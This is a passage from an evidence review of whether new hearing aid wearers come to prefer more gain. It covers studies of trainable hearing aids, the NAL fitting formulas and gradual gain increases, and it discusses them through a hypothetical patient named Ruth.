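Convery, Keidser and Dillon's *A review and analysis* (2005) describes a widespread belief among audiologists that new hearing aid wearers want less gain than experienced ones and gradually come to want more. Convery and colleagues reviewed 14 papers and examined the data from three of them more closely. Those three covered 98 new and 77 experienced wearers. Researchers had measured the gain these wearers used at various times after the fitting. For each person, Convery and colleagues computed the target gain from NAL-R, an older NAL formula, and compared it with the gain the person used.

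In *Do new hearing aid users prefer less low-frequency, high-frequency, or overall gain*, new and experienced wearers did not differ significantly in the gain they preferred, and the difference was at most 2 dB. New wearers' preferences did not change over the first 12 months.

One of the three data sets came from Horwitz and Turner, whose new wearers doubled their benefit on a speech test over 18 weeks. Their 13 participants are a small part of the pooled data, but that evidence includes a clear improvement in performance and no sign of a rise in preferred gain, which is a good reason not to infer either change from the other.

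Keidser, O'Brien and colleagues (2008) then ran a study designed to answer this question, *Variation in preferred gain with experience for hearing-aid users*. They fitted 50 new and 26 experienced wearers with aids from the same product family. Each aid had three programs. One followed the NAL-NL1 formula, another had less bass and the third had less treble. Wearers could also adjust the volume. The researchers measured the gain that new wearers preferred in daily life 1, 4 and 13 months after the fitting, and the gain that experienced wearers preferred only at one month.

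This time, relative to the formula's prescription, new wearers preferred less gain than experienced ones, and the gap grew with the severity of their hearing loss. New wearers with greater losses came to prefer more gain over the following year, but they had not fully adapted at 13 months. Keidser and colleagues recommended managing gain adaptation in new wearers with more than a mild loss.

The researchers also measured the levels that participants found comfortable, to test whether preferred gain changed because amplified sound gradually seemed less loud and wearers could tolerate more of it. They found that changes in loudness perception did not account for the change in preferred gain.

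### Why the two studies disagree

The results conflict less than they seem to, because adaptation that occurs only in people with greater hearing loss is easy to miss in an average. Suppose a third of new wearers initially want 4 dB less than experienced wearers with similar hearing, and the rest don't differ. The average difference would then be 1.3 dB, which is smaller than the 2 dB difference that Convery and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

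The pooled data also came from three separate studies, none of which was designed to compare new and experienced wearers' preferences with everything else held constant. Keidser and her co-authors made this criticism themselves in 2006, noting that nobody had yet controlled all the relevant factors. The 2008 study used the same product family and formula for everyone, which is a reason to give its result more weight.

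However, the 2008 study measured the experienced wearers' preferences only once, so it could not show whether those preferences also rose over the year. The experienced wearers may also have always preferred more gain, because people who could not tolerate amplification have mostly stopped wearing their aids. Some new wearers whose adaptation looked incomplete at 13 months may therefore never come to prefer as much gain as the experienced wearers.

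Many people want less gain than a formula prescribes, however long they have worn hearing aids. *A patient adjusted fine tuning approach for optimizing the hearing aid response* (Hearing Review, 2011) cites a summary of five studies with 189 wearers, in which 49% preferred a gain within 2 dB of the NAL-NL1 target and 46% preferred less. In the 2008 study, half of all participants preferred the program with less treble, and nothing in their hearing tests predicted which participants would prefer it. Ruth's wish for less treble might therefore be temporary or lasting.

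People who have worn hearing aids can still be new to amplification at some frequencies. *Achieved Gain and Subjective Outcomes for a Wide-Bandwidth Contact Hearing Aid* describes a device that amplifies sounds up to 10,000 hertz. Most participants had worn hearing aids before, but never with amplification above 6,000 hertz. After audiologists adjusted the devices at the first fitting, the gain between 6,000 and 10,000 hertz matched what the CAM2 formula recommends for inexperienced wearers, while the gain at lower frequencies was closer to the standard prescription. This fits the idea that people want less gain where amplification is new to them. But the comparison dates from the first fitting, so it doesn't show whether they later wanted more. The standard prescription may also be too high above 6,000 hertz.

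Neither Convery and colleagues' data nor the 2008 study can show whether gain adaptation is induced. In the 2008 study, everyone had the same three programs and a volume control, so what people heard depended on what they already preferred.

### Six months with more treble

Munro and Lutman came closer to testing whether exposure changes preference. They fitted 16 older people with a hearing aid in one ear and had them wear it for 24 weeks at a standard setting, which gave 26 to 29 dB of gain in the treble. Every four weeks, the participants listened to speech in quiet and in noise, and compared this setting with an alternative for comfort, clarity and overall preference. They never wore the alternative outside these sessions. It gave 3 dB less gain at 2,000 hertz, rising to 16 dB less at 6,000 hertz.

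On the first day, the new users found the standard setting slightly clearer but the alternative more comfortable, and they preferred the alternative overall. Six months of listening to the standard setting produced no statistically significant change in any of these judgments. If familiarity alone created a preference, their preferences should have shifted toward the setting they wore every day.

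With 16 people, the experiment could have missed a small shift. The aids were also linear, amplifying loud sounds as much as soft ones, so loud treble may have stayed uncomfortable, a problem that a modern aid with compression would avoid. Even so, a reduction of 8 to 16 dB across much of the treble is far larger than the changes listeners struggle to notice, and participants had seven chances to change their minds.

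### Getting used to unpleasant sounds

Clinicians who expect gain adaptation are often thinking of particular sounds, such as Ruth's refrigerator or rustling paper. Mueller and Powers argued in 2001 that wearers often adjust to changes in amplification, depending on loudness and the sounds around them, and that audiologists should allow for this in fitting and counselling. According to a talk in AudiologyOnline's *Siemens Expert Series Implementing Gain*, almost everyone believes that soft, high-pitched sounds cause the most trouble at first.

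The studies reviewed by Wentzel and colleagues provide little evidence that trouble with unpleasant sounds soon fades. Metselaar and colleagues surveyed wearers 6 and 26 weeks after their fittings. First-time wearers reported more benefit than experienced ones in conversation and background noise, but more problems with unpleasant sounds. Karawani and colleagues found that people had more trouble with unpleasant sounds after six months with hearing aids than before they got them. Some increase is unavoidable because hearing aids make more sounds audible, but six months of use had not eliminated it.

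Dawes and Munro asked new and experienced hearing aid wearers to rate how annoying and distracting they found background noise during a listening task. The new wearers' ratings did not change over 30 days. Experienced wearers found the noise more bothersome than new wearers did, although the groups were similar in age and hearing. If people grew used to amplified noise with time, the experienced wearers should have found it less bothersome.

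### Wearers who set their own hearing aids

Researchers can also look for gain adaptation in hearing aids that people buy without a prescription and adjust themselves. In *Gain Analysis of Self-Fitting Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids*, Knoetze, Manchaiah and colleagues (2025) followed 15 new wearers with mild to moderate hearing loss. Each person set up their aids with a phone app and could readjust them at any time. The researchers measured the gain in the ear canal within five days, and again after about 1, 4, 6 and 13 months.

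The gain participants chose generally started below the NAL-NL2 target and did not change significantly over the year for soft, average or loud speech. Three people dropped out because they saw no benefit and two more missed the final visit, so the last measurements come from about ten people. Knoetze and colleagues did not record when participants used the app. Participants' preferences may have stayed the same, or they may have wanted more gain but not bothered to change a setting that was good enough. They may also have become used to the low gain they started with.

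Despite these results, Knoetze and colleagues suggest that manufacturers consider software that raises the gain automatically, citing a 2008 study by Keidser and colleagues. But that study found adaptation in people with greater hearing loss, while the participants in Knoetze's study had mild to moderate loss and left their gain roughly unchanged. Knoetze and colleagues also cite a trial by Almufarrij and colleagues, in which new wearers compared two settings at home. Their preferences stayed stable over six weeks, and only about a fifth asked for any change in gain.

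In *Preset Hearing Aid Program Selection in Low-Income Communities*, Croucamp, Frisby and colleagues (2025) found that preferences changed more among the 36 adults they followed in three South African communities. Trained community health workers fitted the participants with hearing aids that had four preset programs, which they could switch between using a control on the aid. The health workers recorded the program in use at the fitting and again after two weeks, two months and six months.

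At the fitting, participants most often chose the program for high-frequency hearing loss (34%). After six months, they most often chose the one for low-frequency loss (38%). Two audiologists had matched a program to each person's hearing test and had not recommended the low-frequency program to anyone. If new wearers gradually came to accept the treble they needed, their choices should have shifted toward the high-frequency program.

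The trend away from the recommended program is weaker than the published percentages suggest. Croucamp and colleagues report that the share of participants using that program in the left ear fell from 42% to 28%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Both percentages are out of all 36 participants, although only 29 attended the last visit. Among those whose program the health workers could check, the share fell from 43% to 34%. The study also gives two figures for how many people ever changed program, 81% in one place and 73% in another. Since the hearing aids kept no log, a program noted at a visit may have been a firm choice or just the last one the wearer had tried.

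### How large, common and slow gain adaptation is

The average new wearer's preferred gain probably rises by no more than about 2 dB in the first year, and it may not rise at all. People with greater hearing losses may change more, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one study, and nobody has a reliable figure for how many of them adapt. When preferred gain adapts, it seems to take more than a year. Acclimatization, the improvement in understanding speech, appears mostly within the first three months, so wearers do not seem to raise their preferred gain as soon as they understand more speech.

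Ruth's preferred treble gain rose by 4 dB in three months, a larger and faster change than her audiologist would expect from these studies. Two self-adjustments on the same afternoon can easily differ by 6 or 7 dB, so preference noise or a different starting gain is a more likely explanation than gain adaptation, unless her preferred gain keeps rising at later visits.

Clinicians believe in gain adaptation more firmly than the evidence supports. Hoppe and Hesse state as fact that most new wearers cannot at first tolerate the amplification they need, and that getting used to it can take weeks or months. *Characteristics of Older Adults Seeking Hearing Aids for the First Time* reports that 87% of the people trying hearing aids in a study in mainland China received less gain than their hearing tests indicated they needed. It attributes this partly to new wearers' preference for lower gain and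 their need for time to acclimatize. Yet the talk on AudiologyOnline acknowledges that little research has examined how well software features based on this belief work.

Everyday practice can also make the belief look better supported than it is. If an audiologist starts new wearers on low gain and raises it by 3 dB a few months later, most of them will accept the change. But many would have accepted the higher gain on the first day, because listeners are often content with any setting within a range of several decibels.

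## Field trials of hearing aids that learn from the wearer

Ruth sees her audiologist a few times a year, but a trainable hearing aid can learn every day from how she adjusts the volume. Trials of these aids avoid two weaknesses of laboratory tests, because wearers judge the sound in everyday places, such as kitchens and cafés, and have weeks to change their minds. During a trial, the aid can also change what wearers prefer.

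### How a trainable hearing aid works

In *Trainable Hearing Aids*, a talk in a seminar series run by the manufacturer Siemens, Mueller (2014) says that the aid logs the type of sound around the wearer (such as music, or speech in noise), its level, and the gain the wearer chose. It averages these records over days or weeks and uses the result as its new default for similar sounds. If Ruth turns the volume down by 2, 4 and 3 dB on three visits to a noisy café, the aid will eventually start 3 dB lower whenever it detects speech in noise.

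The aid can also fill in settings that the wearer never chose. In Mueller's example, a man selects 25 dB of gain for music at 60 dB, 20 dB at 65 dB and 10 dB at 75 dB. He evidently likes music to reach his ear at about 85 dB, so the aid can predict that he will want 15 dB of gain for music at 70 dB.

Manufacturers differ in when the aid records the gain. An event-based aid records it only when the wearer adjusts it, while a time-based aid records it at regular intervals, perhaps once a minute. Suppose Ruth sits in the café for an hour at the default and then turns the volume down by 3 dB for another half hour. An event-based aid would log a preference for 3 dB less, while a time-based aid would log an average of 1 dB less. The time-based average treats the hour without adjustments as a preference for the default, although Ruth may just have been busy talking. Time-based logging therefore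 makes the result depend on the starting gain, even if the starting gain has no effect on what Ruth wants.

The first commercial trainable aids, which appeared in 2006, learned only the overall volume. If people who disliked loud sounds spent a lot of time around them and kept turning the volume down, the aid would learn to give less gain to everything, and soft speech could become inaudible. The Hearing Review's *Finding Optimum Gain, Compression, and Frequency Shape in Different Listening Situations* gives this problem as the reason Siemens introduced an aid in 2008 that learned separate gains for soft and loud sounds.

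### Whether wearers prefer the settings they have trained

Zakis, Dillon and McDermott (2007), in *The Design and Evaluation of a Hearing Aid with Trainable Amplification Parameters*, tested a body-worn prototype. Eighteen people with hearing loss started from settings based on the NAL-NL1 formula and trained the device for one to four weeks. They turned a dial until they liked the sound, then pressed a button to vote for that setting. According to Walravens, they ended up with an average of about 4 dB less treble than they started with.

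Thirteen of them then spent a week comparing the trained settings with the original ones. They could switch between the two in everyday situations and vote for the better one. Neither they nor the researchers running the trial knew which was which. Nine people voted significantly more often for the trained settings and one for the original settings, while three had no significant preference.

The trained settings included noise suppression, which the original ones lacked, so eight people repeated the comparison with noise suppression switched off. The result did not change significantly for seven of them, so their preference came mainly from the gain they had trained. The comparison was also blind, so the wearers' expectations of a personalised setting cannot explain the preference.

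This is good evidence that people can improve on a formula, but five of the original 18 did not take part in the comparison, and they may have been less pleased with their results. Zakis, Dillon and McDermott were also among the inventors on a 2003 patent for a trainable hearing aid. Everyone started training from a prescribed gain, which matters more for judging what the aid had learned. A wearer who preferred the trained setting to the prescription might have liked a quite different setting just as much.

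Keidser and Alamudi (2013), in *Real-Life Efficacy and Reliability of Training a Hearing Aid*, found a weaker result with a newer device. Their 26 participants, whose median age was 79, wore the prescribed settings for three weeks, trained the aids for another three, and then compared the two settings for two weeks. Ten participants gave reliable answers and had changed the prescription enough for a useful comparison, and eight of them preferred the trained settings. Of the other 16, eight had changed little and reported no preference, and eight gave unreliable answers.

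Keidser and Alamudi then reset the aids to the prescription, and 19 people trained them again. For 12 of the 19, the changes from the second training correlated significantly with those from the first. This suggests that training captures more than preference noise. However, the aids started from the same prescription both times, so the agreement does not show that a wearer would reach the same setting from a different starting point.

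People also train their aids less when nobody encourages them to experiment. Walravens told the participants in the field trial that they could adjust the aids if they wanted to, and that the aids would try to learn from them. The median number of adjustments fell from 21 a week in the first two weeks to 9 a week in the following four. After six weeks, 89% of the gain and compression measures were still within 2 dB of the prescription. Participants who had trained their aids rated their aids no higher than participants who had not. The manufacturer Sivantos lent the aids.

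### Training the same aid from two starting gains

Mueller, Hornsby and Weber (2008) noticed that earlier studies usually started people at the gain prescribed by the NAL formula, and usually found that they preferred gain close to it. For *Using Trainable Hearing Aids to Examine Real-World Preferred Gain*, they therefore asked 22 experienced wearers to train an aid twice, for 10 to 14 days each time. The aid started 6 dB above the NAL-NL1 target in one period and 6 dB below it in the other, in random order. They encouraged participants to adjust the volume whenever they needed to, but did not tell them that the aid was learning.

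The average trained gain was about 4 dB above target after the high start and about 5 dB below target after the low start, a difference of about 9 dB in the same people. A wearer with a single preferred gain should have trained the aid to roughly the same gain both times.

These averages come from 12 of the 22 participants. The researchers excluded the other ten from the main analysis because they may have reached the limits of the volume control, which allowed changes of up to 8 dB in either direction. From the high start, wearers could go no lower than 2 dB below target. Someone who always wanted 5 dB below target could reach that level from the low start but not from the high one, so including her would have exaggerated the effect of the starting gain.

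Leaving these people out may have introduced a different bias. People who seldom touch the volume control will never reach its limits, so they may be overrepresented among the remaining 12. In the 2014 talk, Mueller gives slightly different averages, 2 to 3 dB above target and 4 to 5 dB below, which would put the gap at 6 to 8 dB. The starting gain clearly had an effect either way, but the size of that effect is less certain than the published 9 dB suggests.

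The two starting gains were 12 dB apart and the trained gains were 9 dB apart, so three quarters of the original difference survived:

persistence = 9 / 12 = 0.75

If each trained gain became the next starting gain and persistence stayed at 0.75, the gap after n rounds of training would be 12 × 0.75ⁿ dB. It would shrink from 12 dB to 9, 6.75 and 5.1 dB over the first three rounds, and fall below 2 dB after seven rounds, or about 14 weeks. Both sequences would approach a gain 2 dB below target. This is only an illustration, because nobody ran the later rounds, and it is sensitive to the first result. With Mueller's smaller gap of 6 to 8 dB after one round, persistence would be between 0.5 and 0.67, and the gap after three rounds would be between 1.5 and 3.6 dB.

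The repeated self-adjustments in Keidser and colleagues' laboratory experiment suggest that persistence may not stay constant. Listeners changed the gain by more than 4 dB on average in the first round. In later rounds, most changed it by less than 1 dB, although a few kept making larger changes, especially in the treble. If each adjustment had closed a fixed share of the distance to one ideal setting, such a sharp drop would mean that listeners had nearly reached it. But their settings still depended on where they had started, so most had apparently stopped because they were satisfied. If wearers of trainable aids do the same, the gap in the crossover trial would shrink from 12 dB to 9 dB and then stay there.

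In the questionnaires, wearers rated loudness as more appropriate, and were more satisfied with it, in the period that started below target than in the one that started high. After the high start, they could have turned the gain down toward the level they rated better, but on average they stopped well short of it. Wearers may therefore stop adjusting once a trained setting is good enough, even if they would like another setting more.

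### Satisfied wearers who trained to a higher gain

If people come to prefer whatever they are used to, years with one hearing aid should give a wearer a firm preference for its gain. Mueller and Hornsby (2014), in another article titled *Trainable Hearing Aids*, tested whether experienced wearers would train new aids to sound like their old ones. The 20 participants had worn hearing aids for at least two years and were satisfied with them. One university clinic had fitted them all, usually by starting from the manufacturer's formula and then adjusting the gain based on patients' comments. Their old aids generally gave less gain than the NAL-NL1 target, particularly for soft speech.

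The researchers set the new aids to the target and sent the participants home for two weeks with a remote control and a diary of suggested situations in which to listen and adjust the aids. By the end, the participants had reduced the treble a little, but on average they were still using about 5 to 10 dB more gain for soft and conversational speech than on their old aids. For soft speech, 55% were using at least 10 dB more. The treble they chose for loud speech was about the same as on their old aids.

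Slightly more than half of the participants ended within 3 dB of the starting gain for soft speech. Ignoring the controls does not explain why their aids stayed near the target, since every participant made at least 130 adjustments. One person trained the gain for soft speech down by about 17 dB, and results like this make some audiologists reluctant to switch learning on.

People whose old gain was well below target still tended to finish below target with the new aids. They may have carried over a habit from the old aids, or a lasting preference for less gain may have influenced both results. Mueller and Hornsby could not tell which, because they had no record of what these people would have chosen before they ever wore a hearing aid.

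Mueller and Hornsby doubt that the participants would have trained the gain up to the target if the new aids had started at their old gain. They seem likely to be right, given the 2008 crossover, but they did not include a group that started at the old gain. They also did not measure whether participants were more satisfied than before. The new aids may have differed from the old ones in other ways, such as how they handled noise, which could have made a higher gain easier to accept. Siemens made the aids in the trial, and Mueller was the company's senior audiology consultant.

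Still, these people had been satisfied with their old gain, and two weeks later many were using 10 dB more for soft speech and had not turned it down. If Ruth tells her audiologist that she is happy with her aid, he can conclude that its gain is acceptable to her, but not that she would reject a much higher one.

### Whether to wait before switching learning on

If a hearing aid starts learning on the first day, its default settings could continue to reflect a new wearer's initial dislike of everyday sounds. Palmer (2012), in *Implementing a Gain Learning Feature*, tested whether it is better to let people get used to the prescribed gain before learning begins.

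The trial randomly assigned 36 first-time wearers to two groups of 18 (Palmer and Zhang, 2012, give more detail in their slides). Everyone started with gain that made soft, moderate and loud sounds audible without discomfort. Learning was switched on from the first day in one group and after four weeks in the other. The trial was double-blind, so the audiologists who measured the outcomes did not know how the aids were set.

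After eight weeks, the group that had started learning immediately could hear less of soft speech. Mueller said in a talk that the speech intelligibility index fell by about 4 percentage points in this group, compared with 2 points in the group that waited. A difference of 2 points is trivial for an individual wearer, and Wu and colleagues expected a larger one from reinserting the same aids. Some wearers changed by more than the average, however, and Palmer mentions "a couple of people who tuned themselves right out of audibility".

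The groups did not differ in how well they understood speech in noise, how loud they found everyday sounds or how they rated their aids overall. All 36 then spent ten days with both their prescribed and trained settings. At the end, 22 chose the trained setting (12 in one group and 10 in the other), 12 chose the prescribed one and two wanted to keep both. If people had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 12 would occur about one time in eight, so the result is weak evidence that training helped.

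The timing result is also hard to interpret, because the group that started immediately had eight weeks of learning and the other had four. The immediate group may have ended with less gain because they had not adapted to the prescription first, or because they had twice as long to turn the aids down. Palmer acknowledges this and explains that the trial was meant to imitate clinics, where people have to decide by a certain date whether to keep their aids. A fair comparison would have followed the second group for another four weeks, so that both groups had eight weeks of learning.

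Palmer concludes that audiologists can reasonably leave learning on from the first fitting, which was already the default on Siemens aids. Siemens helped fund the research, provided hearing aids and published the talk in its seminar series. The data support the more limited conclusion that early learning did no measurable harm to the average wearer within eight weeks.

### Acceptable ranges and changing preferences

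The starting gain may have so much influence because, as in the laboratory, wearers stop adjusting as soon as they reach an acceptable range. In the crossover trial, that range would extend from about 5 dB below target to 4 dB above. Alternatively, days of listening to the starting gain may change what wearers want. Either explanation would produce the 9 dB gap, but only the second involves induced preference change.

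The order of the two periods in the crossover trial helps distinguish them. If two weeks of high gain had made people want more gain, those who began with the high start should have carried some of that preference into the second period and ended it with more gain than people who began with the low start. Mueller (2013), in slides for *Trainable Hearing Aids*, reports that the order made no difference. With so few participants, the trial could have missed a small carry-over, and a preference that forms in days might also fade in days. But a lasting change large enough to explain most of a 9 dB gap should have been visible.

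Exposure alone also does not easily explain the results from Mueller and Hornsby's experienced wearers. They had worn hearing aids for at least two years, mostly at a low gain, yet after two weeks with aids that started at a higher gain, they settled well above their old level. In the laboratory, the 25% of listeners who reliably preferred one setting were also the least influenced by the starting point. These findings fit better with the idea that listeners find a range of settings acceptable.

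The learning software may also account for part of the gap. If an aid updates its default slowly, two weeks may be too short for it to reach the setting the wearer wants. Walravens found that some people's trained settings were still changing after two weeks, although treble gain changed by less than 1 dB on average over the next four weeks. Those aids were a later model that learned separately for six types of sound, so they are only roughly comparable to the 2008 aids. Slow learning could explain a few decibels of the gap, but probably not all nine.

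The evidence that exposure changes preferences comes mainly from the slow gain adaptation that Keidser and colleagues found in new wearers with greater hearing loss. The crossover trial lasted about a month and included only experienced wearers, so it could not have detected a change that takes a year or happens mainly in new wearers. Palmer studied new wearers, but the final comparison came after only two months and the amounts of learning were unequal.

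Both explanations could be true on different timescales. Ruth might at first accept any gain from 5 dB below target to 4 dB above, and stop accepting the higher gains only after a year at the lower end. Her aid would then have helped create the preference it had recorded. Formal models of mutual adaptation describe this kind of loop.

### An experiment that could separate them

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to control what wearers hear for several months and then vary the starting gain independently. They could randomly assign new wearers to a gain 4 dB above or 4 dB below target, with learning and the volume control switched off. After six months, everyone would train the aid twice in random order, once from a high starting gain and once from a low one, with the same two starting gains used in both groups.

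If wearers simply accept a range of settings, the gains they train their aids to will depend on the starting gain at the test, not on which group they were in. If exposure has changed their preferences, the group that lived with the higher gain will end higher from both starts. The experiment could also detect both effects and measure the size of each. Giving everyone the same gain for a few more months and repeating the test would show whether any change in preference lasts.

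The volume control would need a wide range, so that researchers would not have to exclude nearly half the participants again. The trial would also have to be much larger than previous ones. If people's trained gains have a standard deviation of 5 dB, each group would need about 100 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a 2 dB difference between the groups. Some participants would probably drop out because they could not turn their aids down, and if more of them left the high-gain group, those who remained would be the people who had liked high gain from the beginning. Researchers would therefore need to measure everyone's preferred gain from both starting points before the six months began, and follow up with the people who left.

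## Clinical practice: when to follow a new wearer's stated preference

Ruth, a new wearer, says at her fitting that paper rustles too sharply. Her audiologist has to decide whether to turn the treble down before he can find out if she would get used to the sound. If she would, she would lose some speech sounds unnecessarily by having it turned down. But if she wouldn't, leaving it alone may lead her to stop wearing the aid. The people who write fitting formulas and software have already made part of this decision, by building in allowances for new wearers.

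### The correction for experience in NAL-NL2

Mueller compares a woman getting her first hearing aids with an experienced male wearer who has the same hearing loss. At 2,000 hertz, NAL-NL2 prescribes 16 dB of gain for her and 21 dB for him. The gender correction accounts for 2 dB of the difference, and experience accounts for the other 3 dB.

Keidser and Dillon based the experience correction on the same 187 adults as their other changes, and on the 2008 study of new and experienced wearers. New wearers with mild losses wanted no less gain than experienced ones, so the correction starts at zero for very mild losses, grows through the moderate range and then stays constant. Keidser and Dillon had no data to justify a larger correction for profound losses, and they thought it counterproductive to reduce gain further for the people who need it most.

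A correction for new wearers makes sense only if they later want more gain. Keidser and Dillon describe 11 people with moderate losses whom NAL followed for three years. About every six months, NAL measured the gain they commonly used. On average, it rose steadily for two years, by which time it was within the margin of error for experienced wearers with similar losses. This is direct evidence of slow gain adaptation, but it comes from very few people, and presumably only from those who kept wearing their aids. Galster and Stevens (2012) point out in *What's New About NAL-NL2* that the finding behind the correction disagrees with several other studies. Galster worked for Starkey, a manufacturer with its own fitting formulas.

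If the critics are right, the correction gives new wearers about 3 dB less than they would have accepted, which few of them would notice. The correction matters more when an audiologist adds a second reduction. If Ruth asks for 6 dB less than her target and her audiologist agrees, she will have 9 dB less than the formula would prescribe for an experienced woman with the same hearing. Someone also has to change her status from "new" to "experienced" in the software later, or her target will stay reduced.

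Manufacturers' own formulas typically reduce gain for new wearers by more than NAL-NL2 does. For an article in Hearing Review, researchers programmed top-end aids from several manufacturers for the same gently sloping hearing loss in 1998, 2008 and 2013. In the two later rounds, the settings for new wearers typically gave 5 to 6 dB less gain than those for experienced wearers, compared with 3 dB less in NAL-NL2. The researchers suggest that NAL and the manufacturers are considering different periods. NAL's correction reflects small changes over many months, and its data probably missed any adjustment in the first days or weeks. Some manufacturers want to make those weeks easier, so they cut the gain substantially and have the aid restore it automatically, typically within a month. Others cut only 2 or 3 dB and usually keep that reduction in place.

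### How wearers of one formula shape the next

Keidser and Dillon say that when their theory conflicted with what people preferred and did best with, they adjusted the theory. This is sensible because a formula can't help people who won't wear hearing aids set to it. But many of the people whose preferences they used had presumably started from an earlier NAL formula, and wearers often stop adjusting close to their starting gain, so those preferences may partly reflect the earlier formula.

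Suppose wearers' ideal gain is 6 dB below what a formula prescribes, but they stop adjusting halfway there. Researchers will measure a preference for 3 dB less and lower the formula by 3 dB. Wearers of the new formula will again stop halfway, 1.5 dB below it, and the researchers may conclude that the formula is nearly right. Each revision gets closer to the ideal, but the remaining gap is always twice what the researchers measure. If living with a formula also changes what people want, there may be no fixed ideal for the revisions to approach.

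NAL-NL3 draws more directly on how clinicians fitted hearing aids under its predecessor, NAL-NL2. NAL staff report in ENT & Audiology News that clinicians departed from NAL-NL2 targets in consistent ways, particularly for unusual losses such as those worst at low frequencies. The new formula incorporates these patterns, so its targets resemble what clinicians used to reach only after extensive fine-tuning. It also puts less weight on frequencies where speech carries little information or where clinicians rarely met the old target.

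A clinician might miss a target because it was wrong for that patient, because the aid whistled before reaching it, or because the patient complained on the first day. In the last case, a complaint that would have faded after a month could change the formula for everyone. NAL, which earns licence fees from the formula, tried NAL-NL3 at 30 Australian sites with more than 170 clients. Three of its researchers report in another article in ENT & Audiology News that patients preferred it and clinicians found it easier to use. Patients may well like a formula that allows for earlier patients' complaints, whether or not those complaints would have lasted.

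The best evidence that NAL's formulas predict wearers' preferences, and don't merely shape them, comes from a trial by Sabin and colleagues, which Mueller cites. Its 38 participants set their own aids during a month of everyday use, starting from no gain. On average, they chose only 1.8 dB less gain than audiologists had set for them using NAL-NL2, and the two sets of gains correlated at 0.66.

This supports the formula as an average, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the starting gain. In the 2008 crossover trial, people also settled roughly 2 dB below NAL-NL2 when they started low, and far above it when they started high. Sabin's participants, who all began at zero, may likewise have stopped at the lowest gain they found acceptable.

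### Raising the gain gradually

Before hearing aids could change their own gain, the standard advice was to encourage people to get used to the aids that should help them most, even if others sounded better at first. The reason, as Hayes, Pumford and Cornelisse of the manufacturer Unitron explained in 2012, is that wearers can acclimatize only to the amplification they receive, so someone who starts with too little treble and stays there will never learn to use more.

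Telling a wearer "you'll get used to it" can fail, however. According to Mueller and Powers, the wearer may adapt, put up with the aid because it helps, wear it only part of the time, or give it up. Hayes and colleagues rate one of these outcomes as good, one as fair and two as really bad, although how often each occurs matters more than how many are good or bad.

Unitron addressed this with a feature that starts with less gain and a flatter balance of bass and treble, then moves toward the target in steps meant to be too small to notice. Suppose Ruth's target at some frequency is 20 dB and her aid starts at 80% of that, or 16 dB. If the aid adds 5% of the target each week, her gain rises by 1 dB a week and reaches 20 dB after four weeks.

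Hayes and colleagues tested the feature on 16 new and 20 experienced wearers for five weeks, at 5% a week. In a sound booth, the new wearers' ratings of loudness did not change significantly as the gain rose, and their ratings of clarity tended to improve. Participants could turn the volume down if the aids became too loud, but their average adjustments were typically less than 1 dB. Hayes and colleagues concluded that people had no problem adapting.

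They also say that neither group noticed the aids getting louder. This overstates the result a little, because in diaries kept at home, the new wearers' average loudness rating rose from slightly below "comfortable" to slightly above it.

The larger problem is that everyone received the same treatment. No group started at the full target, so the trial can't show that a gradual increase works better than an immediate one. Wearers might have accepted the final gain from the beginning. The trial also can't show that the extra gain made speech clearer, because no group stayed at the lower gain and new wearers might have given higher ratings after five weeks anyway.

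Convery and Keidser included the missing comparison in *Transitioning hearing aid users with severe and profound loss*, though with experienced wearers. Their 23 participants had old aids with settings that differed significantly from those prescribed by an NAL formula for severe losses. Older aids for such losses often give too much bass and too little treble by that standard. In a double-blind trial, the researchers copied each person's old settings into a new aid, then moved one group to the prescription in small steps over 15 weeks while the other group kept the old settings.

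The group that moved to the prescription accepted the change, and its ratings of loudness, sound quality and speech clarity stayed about the same, but its scores on a speech test got worse. When participants compared the two settings directly, both groups preferred the old one overall, although the group that moved liked the prescription more at the end than at the beginning. This suggests that exposure can change a preference, although 15 weeks of it did not reverse the overall preference for the old setting.

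Convery and Keidser still consider a gradual change feasible, but they advise clinicians to attempt it only for a clinical reason and to keep testing speech along the way. The ratings alone would not have revealed the decline.

### Checking audibility and speech understanding

*Differences in Word and Phoneme Recognition in Quiet, Sentence Recognition in Noise* (Valente, Oeding and colleagues, 2018) used speech tests to find out whether matching an aid to a target is worth the effort. Twenty-four first-time wearers used the same aids with two settings, each for four weeks, in random order. One setting was the manufacturer's default. For the other, an audiologist used a probe microphone to match the aid to the NAL-NL2 target. The person who tested the participants did not program the aids.

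With soft speech, the median participant understood 64% of words at the default setting and 79% at the verified one. The verified setting's advantage shrank to about 4 percentage points at ordinary conversational level, and there was no significant difference for loud speech or for sentences in restaurant noise. Of seven questionnaire scales, only the one about background noise showed a small and uncertain advantage.

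Nineteen of the 24 participants (79%) preferred the verified setting and three preferred the default. The other two were undecided at first but eventually chose the verified setting. With so few people, the true share could be from about 58% to 93%, still a majority. Valente and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Abrams and colleagues in which 15 of 22 people also chose the verified setting.

These results count against the fear that new wearers will reject a prescribed gain. All 24 wore the verified setting for a month with no fine-tuning, and the only person who left the study did so because their hearing declined. However, Valente and colleagues used the new-wearer version of the target, so the results do not show that the full target would have done as well. They also excluded people who found moderately loud tones uncomfortable, who are the most likely to reject amplification. They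 asked for preferences only after participants had lived with both settings, so we do not know whether participants liked the verified setting from the start or disliked it on the first day and changed their minds.

The default setting came from one manufacturer and amplified loud sounds almost as much as soft ones, so better compression may explain part of the advantage. Other manufacturers' defaults could perform better or worse.

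The choice of speech test will matter for Ruth. Nelson's participants mostly understood speech about equally well with prescribed and self-adjusted gain, while Valente's did better with prescribed gain mainly when speech was soft. If Ruth would miss 15 more of every hundred softly spoken words with the treble setting she wants, her audiologist can tell her so and let her weigh that against the rustling. If she would miss almost no more, he has little reason to insist on the prescribed setting.

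He should also check whether her complaint is correct. Mueller describes a common error in which amplified sound leaks out of an open fitting, reaches the equipment's reference microphone and causes it to turn the test signal down. The screen then shows the aid on target when its output is 10 dB or more above it. A patient who says this aid is too loud is right, and telling her to get used to it would be a mistake. Many clinics cannot rule out errors of any kind because they do not measure the aid's output. Valente and colleagues estimate that audiologists don't routinely verify 70 to 80% of hearing aids.

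### Starting low so that the wearer keeps the aid

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to care about how an aid sounds on the first day. In the mid-1990s, a large manufacturer that Mueller was consulting for made DSL, a formula developed at a Canadian university, the default for a new aid. Within months, dispensers complained that the aid sounded tinny and whistled, and sales were dismal. Sales rose immediately after the company reduced the gain, especially in the treble, and marked the formula's name with an asterisk.

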